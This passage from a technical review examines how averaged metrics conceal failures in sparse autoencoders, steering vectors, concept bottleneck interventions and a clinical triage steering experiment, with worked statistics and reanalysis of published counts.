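They collected 15 such texts for each latent and asked GPT-4.1-mini to write ten similar ones. A latent's sensitivity is the share of the ten that activate it. To check that failures came from the latents rather than poor imitations, people compared 62 generated texts that had failed to activate a latent with the original examples. They judged 79% indistinguishable from the originals, almost the same as the 83% for real activating texts.

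Average sensitivity fell as dictionaries widened. On Gemma 2 2B, it was 0.92 to 0.94 for SAEs with about 65,000 latents and 0.85 to 0.87 for those with about 1 million. The decline remained after Tian and colleagues controlled for how often latents were active. Widening a dictionary may therefore add latents for rarer concepts while making the average latent less reliable.

The averages also hide some large failures. Of the 1,347 latents in one SAE that scored at least 0.9 for interpretability, 82 responded to at most half of the new texts, and 23 to at most a fifth. If one of those 23 were a latent for self-harm, its clear description would mislead readers into thinking it detects most messages about self-harm.

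Even this test leaves out the rarest latents. Tian and colleagues required each latent to have at least 15 activating texts in 2 million tokens, or about one per 133,000 tokens. They also dropped latents that often failed to respond to shortened versions of their own examples. Together, these rules excluded 51% of latents at the smaller width and 79% at the larger. With 79% excluded, an average of 0.86 for the rest means the average for the whole dictionary could be anywhere from 0.18 to 0.97. Sensitivity had almost no correlation with frequency among the remaining latents, but this doesn't show how the excluded ones behave.

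High sensitivity also doesn't guarantee high recall for a concept. A latent that responds only to outright statements of self-harm could have a sensitivity of 1.0 and miss every hint, because the texts generated to test it would be outright statements too.

A related failure affects concepts that are part of a broader one. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, shows that in an optimal dictionary, no latent is active only when another one is. If self-harm always comes under mental health, an SAE with an accurate latent for each would break this rule, because the self-harm latent would be active only when the mental health latent was. An SAE can avoid this by leaving the mental health latent inactive on messages that the self-harm latent already covers, a problem known as absorption. Someone who monitored only the mental health latent would then miss those messages.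 Dorrell also found that real SAEs meet the conditions for an optimal dictionary on their training data but increasingly fail them on less similar data. A good result on training data may therefore be weak evidence of how an SAE handles texts that are rare in that data but common in use.

### Two ways to weight interpretability scores

Interpretability scores measure how well a description of a latent predicts its activity. A language model uses the description to estimate how strongly the latent will respond to various texts, and the score is the rank correlation between these estimates and the actual activations. Most researchers report the unweighted mean score across latents. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) argue for also weighting each latent by how often it is active.

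Their reason is that someone who enters an ordinary prompt and looks at the active latents will mostly find frequent ones, so those are the ones that need clear descriptions. An uninterpretable latent that is active on a tenth of all tokens causes more trouble than one active on a millionth of them.

They support this with an extreme example. Imagine a dictionary in which a small number of latents do all the reconstruction and have no clear meaning. Its designer pads it with many latents that each respond to one specific pair of words. Invented numbers show how misleading the plain mean can be:

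| Latents | Number | Average active per token | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 3,000 | 1,500 | 0.10 |
| Word pairs | 97,000 | 1 | 0.95 |
| Plain mean | | | 0.92 |
| Frequency-weighted mean | | | 0.10 |

This nearly useless dictionary has a plain mean score of 0.92, but its frequency-weighted mean is very low, as it should be. Filling an SAE with rare, trivial latents can raise its plain mean.

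Frequency weighting has the opposite weakness: it can hide low scores on rare latents. Suppose another dictionary has 1,000 common latents, each active on 5% of tokens and scoring 0.90. It also has 100 rare latents for safety-relevant concepts, each active on one token in 100,000 and scoring only 0.10. The frequency-weighted mean is still 0.90 to two decimal places, while the plain mean falls to 0.83, which at least suggests a problem. Each average therefore reveals a failure that the other hides, as with micro and macro averages for concepts.

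Smith and colleagues recommend plotting both averages but give more attention to the weighted one, which is sensible for judging whether ordinary activity is understandable. The plain mean is more useful for rare concepts, but it can still hide failures on them. If only five of the 1,100 latents in the second dictionary were safety-relevant and scored 0.10, the plain mean would also be 0.90.

The choice affected a real comparison. Smith and colleagues tested a training penalty that discourages latents from being active on a large share of tokens:

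penalty = λ Σ ω_i (1 + ω_i/ω₀)

Here ω_i is the share of tokens on which latent i is active. The second term has little effect when ω_i is much smaller than ω₀, but for very frequent latents it makes the penalty grow with the square of their frequency. SAEs trained this way tended to beat the standard version on the frequency-weighted score, while the unweighted means showed no clear pattern. Smith and colleagues also found that more frequent latents were generally less interpretable, which is one reason the two averages can disagree.

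Neither average can include a concept that has no latent. To count such concepts, researchers need a list that doesn't come from the SAE. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* uses attributes that people have labelled in images. Each attribute counts once in the mean, so the missing latent for purple underparts lowers the score as much as a missing latent for a common colour would.

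This method also allows several latents to represent one attribute together. It picks the latent that best matches the attribute, removes the images that this latent covers, and looks for another that covers the rest, stopping when the combined F1 no longer improves. An attribute split among several latents can therefore still score highly. But the method treats the attribute as present if any of the chosen latents is active, so it could still miss concepts that need two latents to be active at once, as in the New York City example. Wider dictionaries matched more attributes in these tests, but their matched latents tended to respond less well when researchers changed a single attribute in an image.

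### Training on more relevant data

An SAE favours concepts that are common in its training data, so researchers can help it learn a rare concept by making that concept more common in the data. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) use this approach to train specialised SAEs in *Decoding Dark Matter*. They start with a small set of relevant texts, search a large collection for similar ones, and continue training a general SAE on what they find. For physics, they expanded a set of 9,200 tokens into 13.9 million. The specialised SAE had latents associated with more of the rare physics words than a general SAE given extra training on ordinary web text. In the allocation model, this works by raising p_i for the physics concepts.

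Muhamed and colleagues' main result is a 12.5-point gain in worst-group accuracy, which here means the lowest accuracy among male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. They used a classifier that sorts short biographies into professors and nurses. All the professors in its training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier relied heavily on gender. They switched off the latents most responsible for this and tested the classifier on equal numbers from each group.

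| Latents come from | Overall accuracy | Worst group | Worst group after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| General SAE | 88.5% | 76.0% | 89.0% |
| Specialised SAE | 90.2% | 88.5% | 89.5% |
| General SAE, cut to one eighth | 80.5% | 48.6% | 57.1% |
| Specialised SAE, cut to one eighth | 89.6% | 78.8% | 88.5% |

Overall accuracy rose by 1.7 points, so the average greatly understated the benefit to the worst group. But after Muhamed and colleagues retrained the classifier with the gender latents switched off, the advantage of the full-size specialised SAE shrank to half a point. Specialised training helped most when the general SAE was too small, and in that case the gain remained after retraining.

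This experiment is only indirect evidence about rare concepts, because gender is common in biographies and the four test groups were the same size. Muhamed and colleagues also used labelled examples from all four groups to choose which latents to switch off, which may not be possible for a rare safety problem.

Smith and colleagues tried a similar remedy on a safety-relevant concept, harmful intent in users' requests. They continued training Gemma SAEs on chat conversations, which the original training data had lacked. The best single latent became a better detector of harmful intent but still did worse than a linear probe, which was nearly perfect even on new kinds of disguised requests. The interpretability researcher Sam Marks objected in a comment that even a perfect SAE might not make classifiers more reliable on new data. So although the gap shows that the additional training didn't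 produce one latent that could replace the probe, it doesn't prove that the SAE missed the concept.

### Changing the training objective

Muhamed and colleagues also tested a training objective that gives more weight to badly reconstructed examples. Tilted risk minimisation replaces the average loss with

L(t) = (1/t) · log((1/n) Σ e^(t·L_j))

where L_j is the loss on example j and n is the number of examples in a batch. As t approaches zero, the formula becomes the ordinary average. As t grows, it approaches the largest single loss. With nine examples at a loss of 0.1 and one at 1.0, the average is 0.19, but the tilted loss is 0.77 at t = 10 and 0.98 at t = 100. At t = 10, the difficult example has about 99.9% of the influence on the next training step, compared with 10% under the ordinary average.

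In a small test with an SAE of only 64 latents, tilting lowered the largest error and the errors on rare words but slightly raised the average error. In the physics SAE, it increased the share of rare words that had an associated latent and made the latents' descriptions more predictive. The tilted latents tended to respond to a broader range of texts. Muhamed and colleagues describe this as better recall with less precise control, so they favour tilting for detection. (The 12.5-point gain came from a specialised SAE trained with the ordinary average loss.)

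Tilting gives more weight to difficult examples, which aren't always the rare or dangerous ones. Corrupted text, for example, could have a high loss and dominate training. Tilting also can't give more weight to a rare concept in a batch that doesn't contain it. If a concept appears in one token in a million and a batch has 4,096 tokens, only about one batch in 244 includes it. It therefore makes sense to combine tilting with specialised data, where the concept appears more often.

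In more recent work, Vafaii and colleagues try to remove the difference in learning speed directly by adjusting each update for how often features are active. They prove that common and rare features are then learned at the same rate near a solution. Their method, BeFOND, also estimates in several steps which features are present, so that evidence for one explanation can reduce support for an overlapping one. They report a separate F1 score for the least frequent quarter of features in artificial data, and BeFOND had few misses or false alarms on those features.

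BeFOND also did better than the other SAEs tested on activations from Gemma 2 2B. It detected concepts as well as published SAEs after training on about 6 million tokens, compared with their 8 billion, and kept improving as its dictionary widened. These results are averages over standard tests, so they don't show that it finds rare safety-relevant concepts in Gemma. Equal learning rates also don't create more latents, so if a model has more concepts than its SAE has latents, the average loss is still lowest when the latents go to the common concepts.

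## What do average steering scores hide?

An average steering score can rise even while steering pushes a large share of the answers the wrong way. It can also hide complete failures on individual concepts.

### How AxBench scores steering

The steering test in AxBench uses ordinary instructions, such as a request for advice on looking after a wooden table. The model answers while a method steers it towards a concept that usually has nothing to do with the question. Another language model then rates the answer 0, 1 or 2 for how well it includes the concept (C), how well it follows the instruction (I) and how fluent it is (F). The answer's score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, or 0 if any of them is 0:

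score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

Wu and colleagues use ten instructions per concept and try 14 steering strengths. They pick the strength that does best on five of the instructions, score it on the other five, and average the results over 500 concepts.

The harmonic mean prevents a method from scoring well by repeating the concept's name in nonsense. It also allows only five possible scores: 0, 1, 1.2, 1.5 and 2. Every nonzero score is at least 1, so the share of zeros is at least 1 minus the mean. ReFT-r1 averaged 0.543, so at least 45% of its answers scored 0. SAE latents averaged 0.165, so at least 83% of theirs did. Even prompting, which asks the model in words to include the concept, averaged 0.894, so at least 10% of its answers scored 0.

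A score of zero can mean that steering did nothing or that it made the answer incoherent, and both lower the average equally. If a health service steered its model towards mentioning a crisis line, patients would get the usual answer in the first case and gibberish in the second.

Choosing the best steering strength for each concept hides how much the result depends on that choice. Wu and colleagues found that stronger steering always made answers follow the instruction less well, so a strength that suits one concept may be too strong for another. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (Ding, Hu and colleagues, 2026) instead fixes the strength in advance and gives separate pass-or-fail results for control, general ability and robustness. In its hallucination test on Llama-2-7B-Chat, two methods raised accuracy on the steering objective from 58% to 84% and 88%, and two others lowered it to 28%.

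AxBench also steers at fixed layers, which can make steering look worse than it is. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (Robertson, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that the best layer differs from concept to concept. A low score at a fixed layer may therefore mean that the researchers steered at the wrong layer for that concept.

A method that scored 0.55 on 495 concepts and 0 on five concepts related to self-harm would still have a mean of 0.54. Steering with the difference in means scored 0.239 on average, 45% more than SAE latents, but it scored higher in only 58.7% of concept-by-concept comparisons with them, counting ties as half. The mean also depends on which concepts are tested. Wu and colleagues took theirs from descriptions of SAE latents, and acknowledge that these descriptions favour individual words over high-level abstractions. Such a list could easily leave out an abstraction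 like deception.

### Prompts that move the wrong way

A 2024 post, *An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis*, describes how a change inside a model can raise the average outcome while working on only part of the dataset. This can mislead researchers, who often accept a hypothesis if the average outcome is higher with the change than without it. In one of the post's examples, an SAE latent seemed important for working out which of two people in a sentence receives something, but it mattered only when the names came in one order.

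The post's other example is a steering vector for support for gun rights. The average effect rose smoothly as the steering got stronger, but a significant fraction of the prompts moved the opposite way. Invented numbers show how this can happen:

| Prompts | Effect at strength 1 | At strength 2 | At strength 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 prompts | +1.0 | +2.0 | +3.0 |
| 40 prompts | −0.5 | −1.0 | −1.5 |
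| Mean of all 100 | +0.4 | +0.8 | +1.2 |

The mean score rises linearly with steering strength, so a researcher who saw only the mean might well increase the strength. That would make the results worse for 40% of the prompts.

*Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) found that the effect of steering varied widely in size and direction, both between concepts and between prompts for the same concept. On many of the least reliable datasets, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half of the prompts. A likely reason is that the prompts were multiple-choice questions and the steering vector partly encoded a preference for the letter A or B. Such a vector helps when the target answer has the preferred letter and hurts when it has the other one, which would explain why the share was close to half. The researchers had balanced the letters in the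 training data, so balancing alone doesn't prevent the problem.

Changing the style of the training prompts doesn't seem to make steering reliable either. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) compared steering vectors trained with seven types of prompt. All seven types produced a positive effect on average, but often the opposite of the intended effect on individual examples.

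A steering vector is usually the average of the activation differences between paired prompts with and without the target behaviour. This average should suit most prompts if the differences point in similar directions, but it may suit few if they are scattered. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) tested this on 36 datasets, using 250 pairs to make each vector and 500 other prompts to test it. Steering had larger effects, and shifted behaviour the wrong way on fewer prompts, in datasets whose differences were more closely aligned with the vector.

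The 2024 post suggests reporting the variance next to the mean, but warns that high variance can have several causes. For example, it could come from a few prompts that move very far in the right direction. The share of prompts that move the wrong way measures this failure more directly.

### Prompts that resist steering

Steering barely affects some prompts. In *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference*, Becker, Chu and Lao (2026) tested steering on datasets about behaviours such as accepting correction and coordinating with other AI systems. They measured the logit difference, the gap between the model's scores for two possible answers. At standard steering strengths, this gap did not shift meaningfully for about a quarter of the prompts. A strength of 8 shifted it for almost all of them, but the answers often became incoherent or went off topic.

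Becker and colleagues call these prompts "anti-steerable", the usual term for prompts that move the wrong way. Steering makes the answer worse when a prompt moves the wrong way, but leaves it roughly unchanged when steering barely affects the prompt.

A quarter may also be a favourable estimate. Becker and colleagues tested the vectors for ten behaviours on each of ten datasets and highlighted the best result for each dataset. In those results, nearly three quarters of the prompts moved in the intended direction. With each behaviour's own vector, the average was below 60%, and one behaviour's figure was only 40%. The best vector for self-awareness was one for accepting correction, even though it pointed partly away from the self-awareness vector. Using another behaviour's vector may be useful in practice, but its success is poor evidence that it is the model's direction for the concept.

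### Differences between concepts

Steering works far better for some concepts than for others. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) compared 24 families of concepts. For continents, steering raised the probability of the target answer by up to 0.77 in an 8-billion-parameter model. For concepts related to whether a number is odd or even, the effect was typically less than 0.01. According to the paper, a model can represent a concept in a form that doesn't line up with the directions that determine its output, so adding the concept's direction has little effect on what the model writes.

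*Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) steered two models towards 53 mathematical concepts. Each concept's vector was meant to move that concept in a given direction, and it did so for 48 concepts in the larger model and 36 in the smaller one. Strong steering away from a concept worked badly. Subtracting the vector of a broad concept from texts about a narrower one raised the output's score on every concept measured, including the broad one, whose score should have fallen. Safety work often needs to remove a concept, but AxBench wouldn't detect this kind of failure because it measures only whether steering can add one.

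Robertson and colleagues argue that many concepts that seem impossible to steer are only difficult to tune. They studied 20 concepts in three models, searching over layers and strengths for the setting with the best score on a scale from 0 to 100. To explain why some searches took longer, they collected 500 activation differences per concept, from five pairs of contrasting prompts on each of 100 questions. They then calculated what they call granularity:

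granularity = average similarity within a question / average similarity over all pairs

Granularity is 3 if the average similarity between two differences is 0.6 when they come from the same question but 0.2 over all pairs. The concept's direction is then fairly consistent within each question but changes from question to question, so no single vector works well for all of them. Concepts with higher granularity tended to have lower best scores, but the correlation was moderate (−0.46) and accounts for only about a fifth of the variation.

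Robertson and colleagues sped up slow searches by searching only the 15 layers where the activation differences agreed most, which cut the average number of trials needed from 13.7 to 8.2. The average best score changed by only 0.16 points, but this average hides noticeable drops for 8 of the 60 combinations of model and concept, the largest being 10.8 points. The researchers give a way to recognise most of these cases in advance.

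### Is the unit a concept or a prompt?

Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Steering Vector*, found more variation between prompts than between concepts. Their method, FLAS, replaces the fixed steering vector with a small trained network that takes a description of the concept as input and shifts the activations in several steps. With Gemma-2-2B and the same strength for every concept, FLAS scored 1.015 on AxBench concepts that weren't in its training data, compared with 0.762 for prompting.

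Jin and colleagues tested 100 concepts with ten prompts each. The 100 concept averages had a standard deviation of 0.241, while the answer scores within a concept had an average standard deviation of 0.427. They conclude that researchers should treat the concept as the unit of analysis and average the scores for each concept before comparing methods.

The advice is sound, but it doesn't follow from the larger variation between prompts. The better reason is that answers for the same concept tend to have similar scores. Treating 1,000 answers as 1,000 independent results would therefore make the overall mean look more precise than it is. Let σ_c be the standard deviation of the concepts' true averages and σ_p the standard deviation of answers within a concept. With K concepts and m answers for each, the standard error of the overall mean is

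√(σ_c²/K + σ_p²/(K·m))

Part of the measured 0.241 is chance variation, because each concept's average covers only ten answers. Without it, σ_c is about 0.20. With 100 concepts and ten prompts each, the standard error is 0.024. Doubling the prompts per concept lowers it to 0.022, while doubling the concepts lowers it to 0.017. So researchers who want to know how well a method steers in general should test more concepts rather than add prompts.

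A hospital that cares about one concept needs many prompts for that concept. The standard error of a single concept's average is σ_p/√m, or about 0.14 with ten answers, so a concept with a measured score of 1.0 could have a true average of 0.7 or 1.3. With the five answers that AxBench uses, the error would be larger if answers vary by a similar amount. Only more prompts for that concept would reduce it, even if researchers tested hundreds of other concepts. They would also have to look at the separate results to see whether some kinds of prompt fail.

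The finding that prompts matter more than concepts may not apply to other methods. When Jin and colleagues trained FLAS on 1,862 concepts instead of about 16,000, the standard deviation between concepts was 0.389, much closer to the 0.457 within concepts. Training on more concepts mainly reduced the differences between concepts. Some of the variation within concepts is also due to chance, because the model generated its words partly at random and answered each prompt only once.

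The two kinds of variation are also related. Robertson and colleagues found that a concept tended to steer badly when its direction changed from one question to the next. A low average for a concept can therefore result from differences in direction between its prompts.

### Corrections in concept bottleneck models

In a concept bottleneck model, a user intervenes by correcting a concept that the model got wrong. On average, these corrections often help.

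Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, studied the effect of correcting predicted concepts, such as wing colour, in models that use them to identify birds. Researchers commonly give all images of a species the same concept labels, decided by majority vote. This lowers the average error after corrections, but it can make corrections harmful for unusual birds. Most black terns in the data have black underparts, but a few have white ones. With majority labels, the model learns that black terns have black underparts, so if a user correctly changes the colour to white for one of the unusual terns, the model can name the wrong species. For these birds, intervening on the colour reduces the error only when the user sets it to black, which is false.

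Shin and colleagues warn that the same thing could happen to people. If a model guessed occupations from photographs and most physicians in its training data were white, it might recognize an Asian physician as a physician only after getting the person's race wrong. They admit that the example is somewhat exaggerated. Still, such minorities are small by definition, so errors on them barely affect the average.

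Another common practice can raise the average error itself. When part of a bird is hidden, many researchers set all of that part's concepts to "absent", so a hidden black wing counts as not black. Shin and colleagues intervened this way on images where the model had already predicted every concept correctly, and the error rate rose to more than seven times its starting level.

Even a correct change can do harm if the user leaves another mistake in place. Suppose a model labels a message an emergency if it mentions severe pain or trouble breathing. A patient mentions only trouble breathing, but the model detects only severe pain. The two mistakes cancel out, so the model correctly labels the message an emergency. If a nurse removes "severe pain" but doesn't notice that "trouble breathing" is missing, the model will no longer label the message an emergency. Correcting both concepts would have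 kept the label right.

Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, measured how often partial corrections do harm. They used bird-identification models with a side channel for information missing from the list of concepts. Correcting a concept leaves the side channel unchanged, so the two can form a combination that did not occur in training. For each model, they corrected 50 concepts one at a time in 512 random orders.

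| Training | Average change in loss after all corrections | Orders with a harmful step | Average largest rise in loss along the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on errors after all corrections | −0.0019 | 91.2% | 0.0054 |
| Same, plus a penalty whenever one more correction raises the loss | not stated | 51.4% | 0.0004 |

A step is harmful here if the loss after it is higher than with no corrections. The penalty on errors after all corrections worked as intended, since without it a full set of corrections raised the loss by 0.0198. But a test of only the final result would have missed the harm along the way in 91.2% of the correction orders. Real users will usually stop partway, because they can't check every concept in a long list.

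The rises in loss were small, so most of these partial corrections would have changed few answers. But Verghese and colleagues define harm by the average loss over all images, so a step that counts as harmless can still make the answer worse for some images, including those of rare birds like the white-bellied terns.

### Does rarity make steering fail?

None of these studies measures how steering success changes with a concept's frequency in the training data, so the link between rarity and failed steering is an inference from other evidence.

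*What MoE Routing Controls* (2026) comes closest to a direct test. It studies a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks, called experts. The paper steered nine concepts by changing which experts the model used. Religion steered strongly, money about a third as strongly, and law weakly. Medicine, nature, food, travel, emotion and time didn't steer reliably.

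The researchers then tested whether concepts with rarer words are easier to steer, the reverse of the usual worry, and found no evidence that they are. Religion steered best, yet the model was already more likely to use words about religion than words about most of the other concepts. This result is weak evidence about very rare safety-relevant concepts, because all nine concepts are everyday topics and the researchers measured how likely the model was to use the words, which is only a rough guide to how often they appear in training data.

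The inference is strongest for SAEs, because they often have no latent for a rare concept, which leaves a user nothing to clamp. It is weaker for steering vectors made from labelled examples. A shortage of examples is one of the main difficulties with a rare concept, but AxBench provides 144 training examples for every concept, half of which contain it. Its scores therefore don't measure how much the shortage matters.

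Some evidence also suggests that frequency isn't the main influence on steering. Concepts related to odd and even numbers barely steered at all, even though the subject isn't rare. The best predictors of how well a concept steers so far are how consistent its direction is and how well that direction lines up with the model's output. Rare concepts might do worse on both, but these studies don't test that.

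Researchers often exclude rare concepts before testing concept bottleneck models. Shin and colleagues followed earlier work in dropping bird concepts present in fewer than ten species, because a model has too few examples to learn them. Only 112 of the 312 concepts remained, so their results can't show whether corrections work for the other 200.

A more direct test looks feasible because AxBench took its concepts from SAE latents. Researchers could count how often each latent is active in ordinary text and compare that frequency with the concept's steering score. They would need more than five scored answers per concept for reliable results, and the comparison would still leave out any concept too rare to have a latent.

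## What do pooled results hide in a clinical triage experiment?

In a triage experiment published in March 2026, Basu and colleagues tested several interpretability methods on the same safety-critical errors. Half of the 400 cases came from a doctor and half from real patients. The two halves differ so much that some pooled scores are misleading.

### Four attempts to correct missed hazards

One doctor wrote 200 of the cases, including 132 hazards in 18 categories. The other 200 are real messages from patients on Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people on low incomes. Only 12 of these messages are hazards. Three doctors labelled each case independently and settled disagreements by consensus.

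The models read each message and wrote a reply saying whether it contained a hazard and what to do about it. A reply counted as flagging a hazard if it contained a phrase from a fixed list, such as "call 911" or "call your doctor". Without any intervention, Steerling-8B found 51 of the 144 hazards and Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct found 65. The researchers then tried four ways of correcting the misses:

- In Steerling-8B, they overrode the model's own medical concepts. For each case, they chose 20 concepts whose activity differed most between hazards the model had found and hazards it had missed, and set them to a fixed value.
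- In Qwen, they trained an SAE with 16,384 latents on layer 14 and clamped the 20 latents most associated with hazards.
- Activation patching added a direction at Qwen's layer 22. The direction ran from the average activations of missed hazards to the average activations of found ones.
- The truthfulness separator vector (TSV) was the same kind of difference, taken at layer 23, where a probe detected hazards best.

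The last two methods apply almost the same intervention one layer apart, and at strength 5 they had similar net effects (11 and 10 more hazards found). In the table of main results, Steerling's rates cover only the written cases, while Qwen's cover both halves.

| Intervention | Misses corrected | Hits lost | Net change in hazards found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling: hazard concepts set to 0 | 17 of 85 (20%) | 25 of 47 (53%) | −8 |
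| Steerling: hazard concepts set to high values typical of hits | 19 of 85 (22%) | 24 of 47 (51%) | −5 |
| Steerling: random concepts set to 0 | 26 of 85 (31%) | 29 of 47 (62%) | −3 |
| Qwen: hazard latents clamped | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 | 0 |
| Qwen: random latents clamped | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 | 0 |
| Qwen: patching, strength 1 | 6 of 79 (8%) | 6 of 65 (9%) | 0 |
| Qwen: patching, strength 5 | 16 of 79 (20%) | 5 of 65 (8%) | +11 |
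| Qwen: TSV, strength 1 | 5 of 79 (6%) | 5 of 65 (8%) | 0 |
| Qwen: random direction, strength 1 | 7 of 79 (9%) | 7 of 65 (11%) | 0 |
| Qwen: random direction, strength 5 | 3 of 79 (4%) | 9 of 65 (14%) | −6 |
| Qwen: TSV, strength 10 | 19 of 79 (24%) | 4 of 65 (6%) | +15 |

Basu and colleagues conclude that a language model's activations can encode nearly perfect knowledge of a task while current methods correct only a minority of the model's errors. They call this the knowledge-action gap and put it at 53 percentage points, the difference between the probe's AUROC of 98.2% and Qwen's recall of 45.1%. They suggest changing the model's weights, steering several layers at once, or using the probe as a separate monitor that refers cases to a human.

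They acknowledge that they tested two models on one task, with few real hazards. They had to train their own SAE because none existed for this version of Qwen, and they ran out of computing time before completing a random control for TSV at strength 10. The strongest result in the table therefore has no control at the same strength, although at strength 5 the random direction did much worse than TSV.

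The published counts allow further checks. Except where a figure is credited to Basu and colleagues, the calculations below don't appear in their paper.

The 53-point gap is between an AUROC and a recall score, which measure different things. The paper's tables report accuracy, or provide enough to calculate it, for both the probe and Qwen's replies. The probe's accuracy is 96.25% and the replies' is 70.25%, a gap of 26 points, which is still large.

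### Misses that may not have been misses

A refined list of phrases raises Qwen's recall from 0.451 (65 hazards) to 0.729 (105 hazards). The original list missed advice in the third person, such as "contact the patient's healthcare provider". So in about 40 of the 79 supposed misses, Qwen had recommended action.

Basu and colleagues argue that this doesn't bias the estimated effects of steering, because they used the same list before and after. But it could affect both the estimates and the steering vector. If TSV changed "the patient's provider" to "your provider", they could have counted a correction under the original list even though the advice was the same. They also built the vector from the difference between found and missed hazards, and about half of the "missed" group had adequate replies, so the vector may partly represent how Qwen phrases its advice rather than whether it acts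 on a hazard. They don't report the steering results under the refined list, so it's unclear how many of the 19 corrections changed the advice.

Some of the smaller changes may also be due to chance. Qwen's baseline replies used some random word choice, while the patching and TSV runs always used the most likely next word. This difference in settings can change a reply without any steering. It could explain why patching, TSV and a random direction each corrected five to seven misses at strength 1 and lost the same number of hits.

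Steerling's results look even more like chance. If a model flagged a share f of cases at random each time, a second run would correct a share f of its misses and lose a share 1 − f of its hits, so the two rates would add up to 100%. Setting random concepts to 0 gave a correction rate of 31% and a disruption rate of 62%, and the unrounded rates add up to 92%. Steerling's answers after this intervention were therefore only weakly related to its earlier ones. A repeat run with no intervention would show how much of the disruption happens anyway, but the paper doesn't report one.

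The paper also makes the harm to Steerling look larger than it was. It reports a net effect of −33.2 percentage points from setting hazard concepts to 0, which it gets by subtracting the disruption rate from the correction rate. But the correction rate is a share of 85 misses, while the disruption rate is a share of 47 hits. Steerling detected 47 of the 132 written hazards before the change and 39 after it, so recall fell by 6 percentage points.

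The SAE intervention changed no answers in any condition, including the random one. Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers of the model compensated for the change at layer 14. That is possible, but the intervention also replaced the activations with the SAE's reconstruction of them, and an imperfect reconstruction would normally change at least a few answers. The SAE had been trained on only 62,662 tokens, compared with 8 billion for the published Gemma SAEs described earlier. A software fault could also have kept the intervention from reaching the model, and the paper doesn't report a check that would rule this out.

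### Qwen on written and real cases

On the real messages, Qwen is 86.5% accurate but finds only 3 of the 12 hazards. A system that called every message harmless would be 94% accurate and find none.

| Qwen without intervention | Written cases | Real messages | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazards | 132 of 200 (66%) | 12 of 200 (6%) | 144 of 400 (36%) |
| Cases flagged | 84 (42%) | 21 (10.5%) | 105 (26%) |
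| Recall | 47% | 25% | 45% |
| Precision | 74% | 14% | 62% |
| Accuracy | 54% | 86.5% | 70% |
| Accuracy of the best constant answer | 66% (always "hazard") | 94% (always "harmless") | 64% (always "harmless") |
| Matthews correlation, as published | 0.134 | 0.100 | 0.280 |
| Matthews correlation, from the counts | 0.140 | 0.120 | 0.322 |

Qwen beats the best constant answer by 6 points on the pooled cases but loses to a constant answer by 12 points on the written cases and 7.5 on the real ones. The pooled comparison is easier because no single constant answer works well on both halves. Pooled recall is also a poor measure of performance on real messages, since 92% of the hazards are written cases. If Qwen had missed all 12 real hazards, its pooled recall would have fallen only from 45% to 43%.

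The Matthews correlation, which measures how closely a model's flags follow the true labels, is more than twice as high on the pooled cases as on either half. The pooled correlation can exceed both because it is not an average of the two. The published values differ slightly from those calculated from the paper's counts, but the order is the same.

The numerator of the correlation is the covariance between labels and flags. For two halves of equal size, it splits into

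pooled covariance = (C₁ + C₂)/2 + (π₁ − π₂)(q₁ − q₂)/4

where C₁ and C₂ are the covariances within the halves, π₁ and π₂ are the shares of hazards, and q₁ and q₂ are the shares of cases flagged. For Qwen, this gives

(0.0328 + 0.0087)/2 + (0.66 − 0.06)(0.42 − 0.105)/4 = 0.021 + 0.047 = 0.068

About 70% of the pooled covariance therefore comes from the difference between the halves. Qwen flags more cases in the half with more hazards, which raises its pooled score even though it is poor at picking out hazards within each half.

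A difference in prevalence alone isn't enough to cause this. Steerling was tested on the same cases but flagged nearly equal shares of the two halves, 31.5% of written cases and 33% of real ones. Its pooled correlation, 0.051 when calculated from the counts, lies between its correlations on the written cases (0.123) and the real ones (0.002). Pooling can therefore change how models compare. Qwen's pooled score is about six times Steerling's, but on the written cases their scores are nearly equal, at 0.140 for Qwen and 0.123 for Steerling.

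Some of Qwen's extra flags on doctor-written cases may be reasonable, since doctors write clearer emergencies than patients do. But a health service would use the model on real patient messages, where telling the two sources apart can't help.

### How much of the probe's score could come from the source?

In the pooled data, a case's source alone is enough to detect hazards fairly well. A rule that flags every written case and no real message would find 132 of the 144 hazards, missing all 12 in the real messages. It would be 80% accurate, 10 percentage points higher than Qwen, with a Matthews correlation of 0.625 and an AUROC of 0.83.

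AUROC compares each hazard with each harmless case, and in most of these pairs the two come from different halves.

| Hazard | Harmless case | Pairs | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written | Real | 24,816 | 67% |
| Written | Written | 8,976 | 24% |
| Real | Real | 2,256 | 6% |
| Real | Written | 816 | 2% |

The source rule orders the first group correctly and the last group wrongly. It ties on the other two, which count as half right, so it scores 0.83. A probe that also separated the written cases perfectly would score 0.95, even if it ranked all the real messages last and in random order. That probe would be useless for checking the patients' messages.

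The actual probe scored higher than that, which limits how much it can have relied on the source. Its AUROC of 0.982 means that it misordered only about 680 of the 36,864 pairs. Even if all of those errors were between written cases, its AUROC on the written half would be about 0.92, so the probe does distinguish written hazards from written harmless cases. If all the errors were between real messages, however, its AUROC on the real half would be only about 0.70. These limits are approximate because the published score comes from cross-validation, with each probe tested on a fifth of the cases.

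Accuracy could hide even more failures on real messages. The probe made 15 errors in 400 cases, so it could have missed all 12 hazards in real messages and still been 96.25% accurate. Basu and colleagues suggest using the probe as a monitor, but that depends on how well it works on real messages, and they don't report results separately for the two halves.

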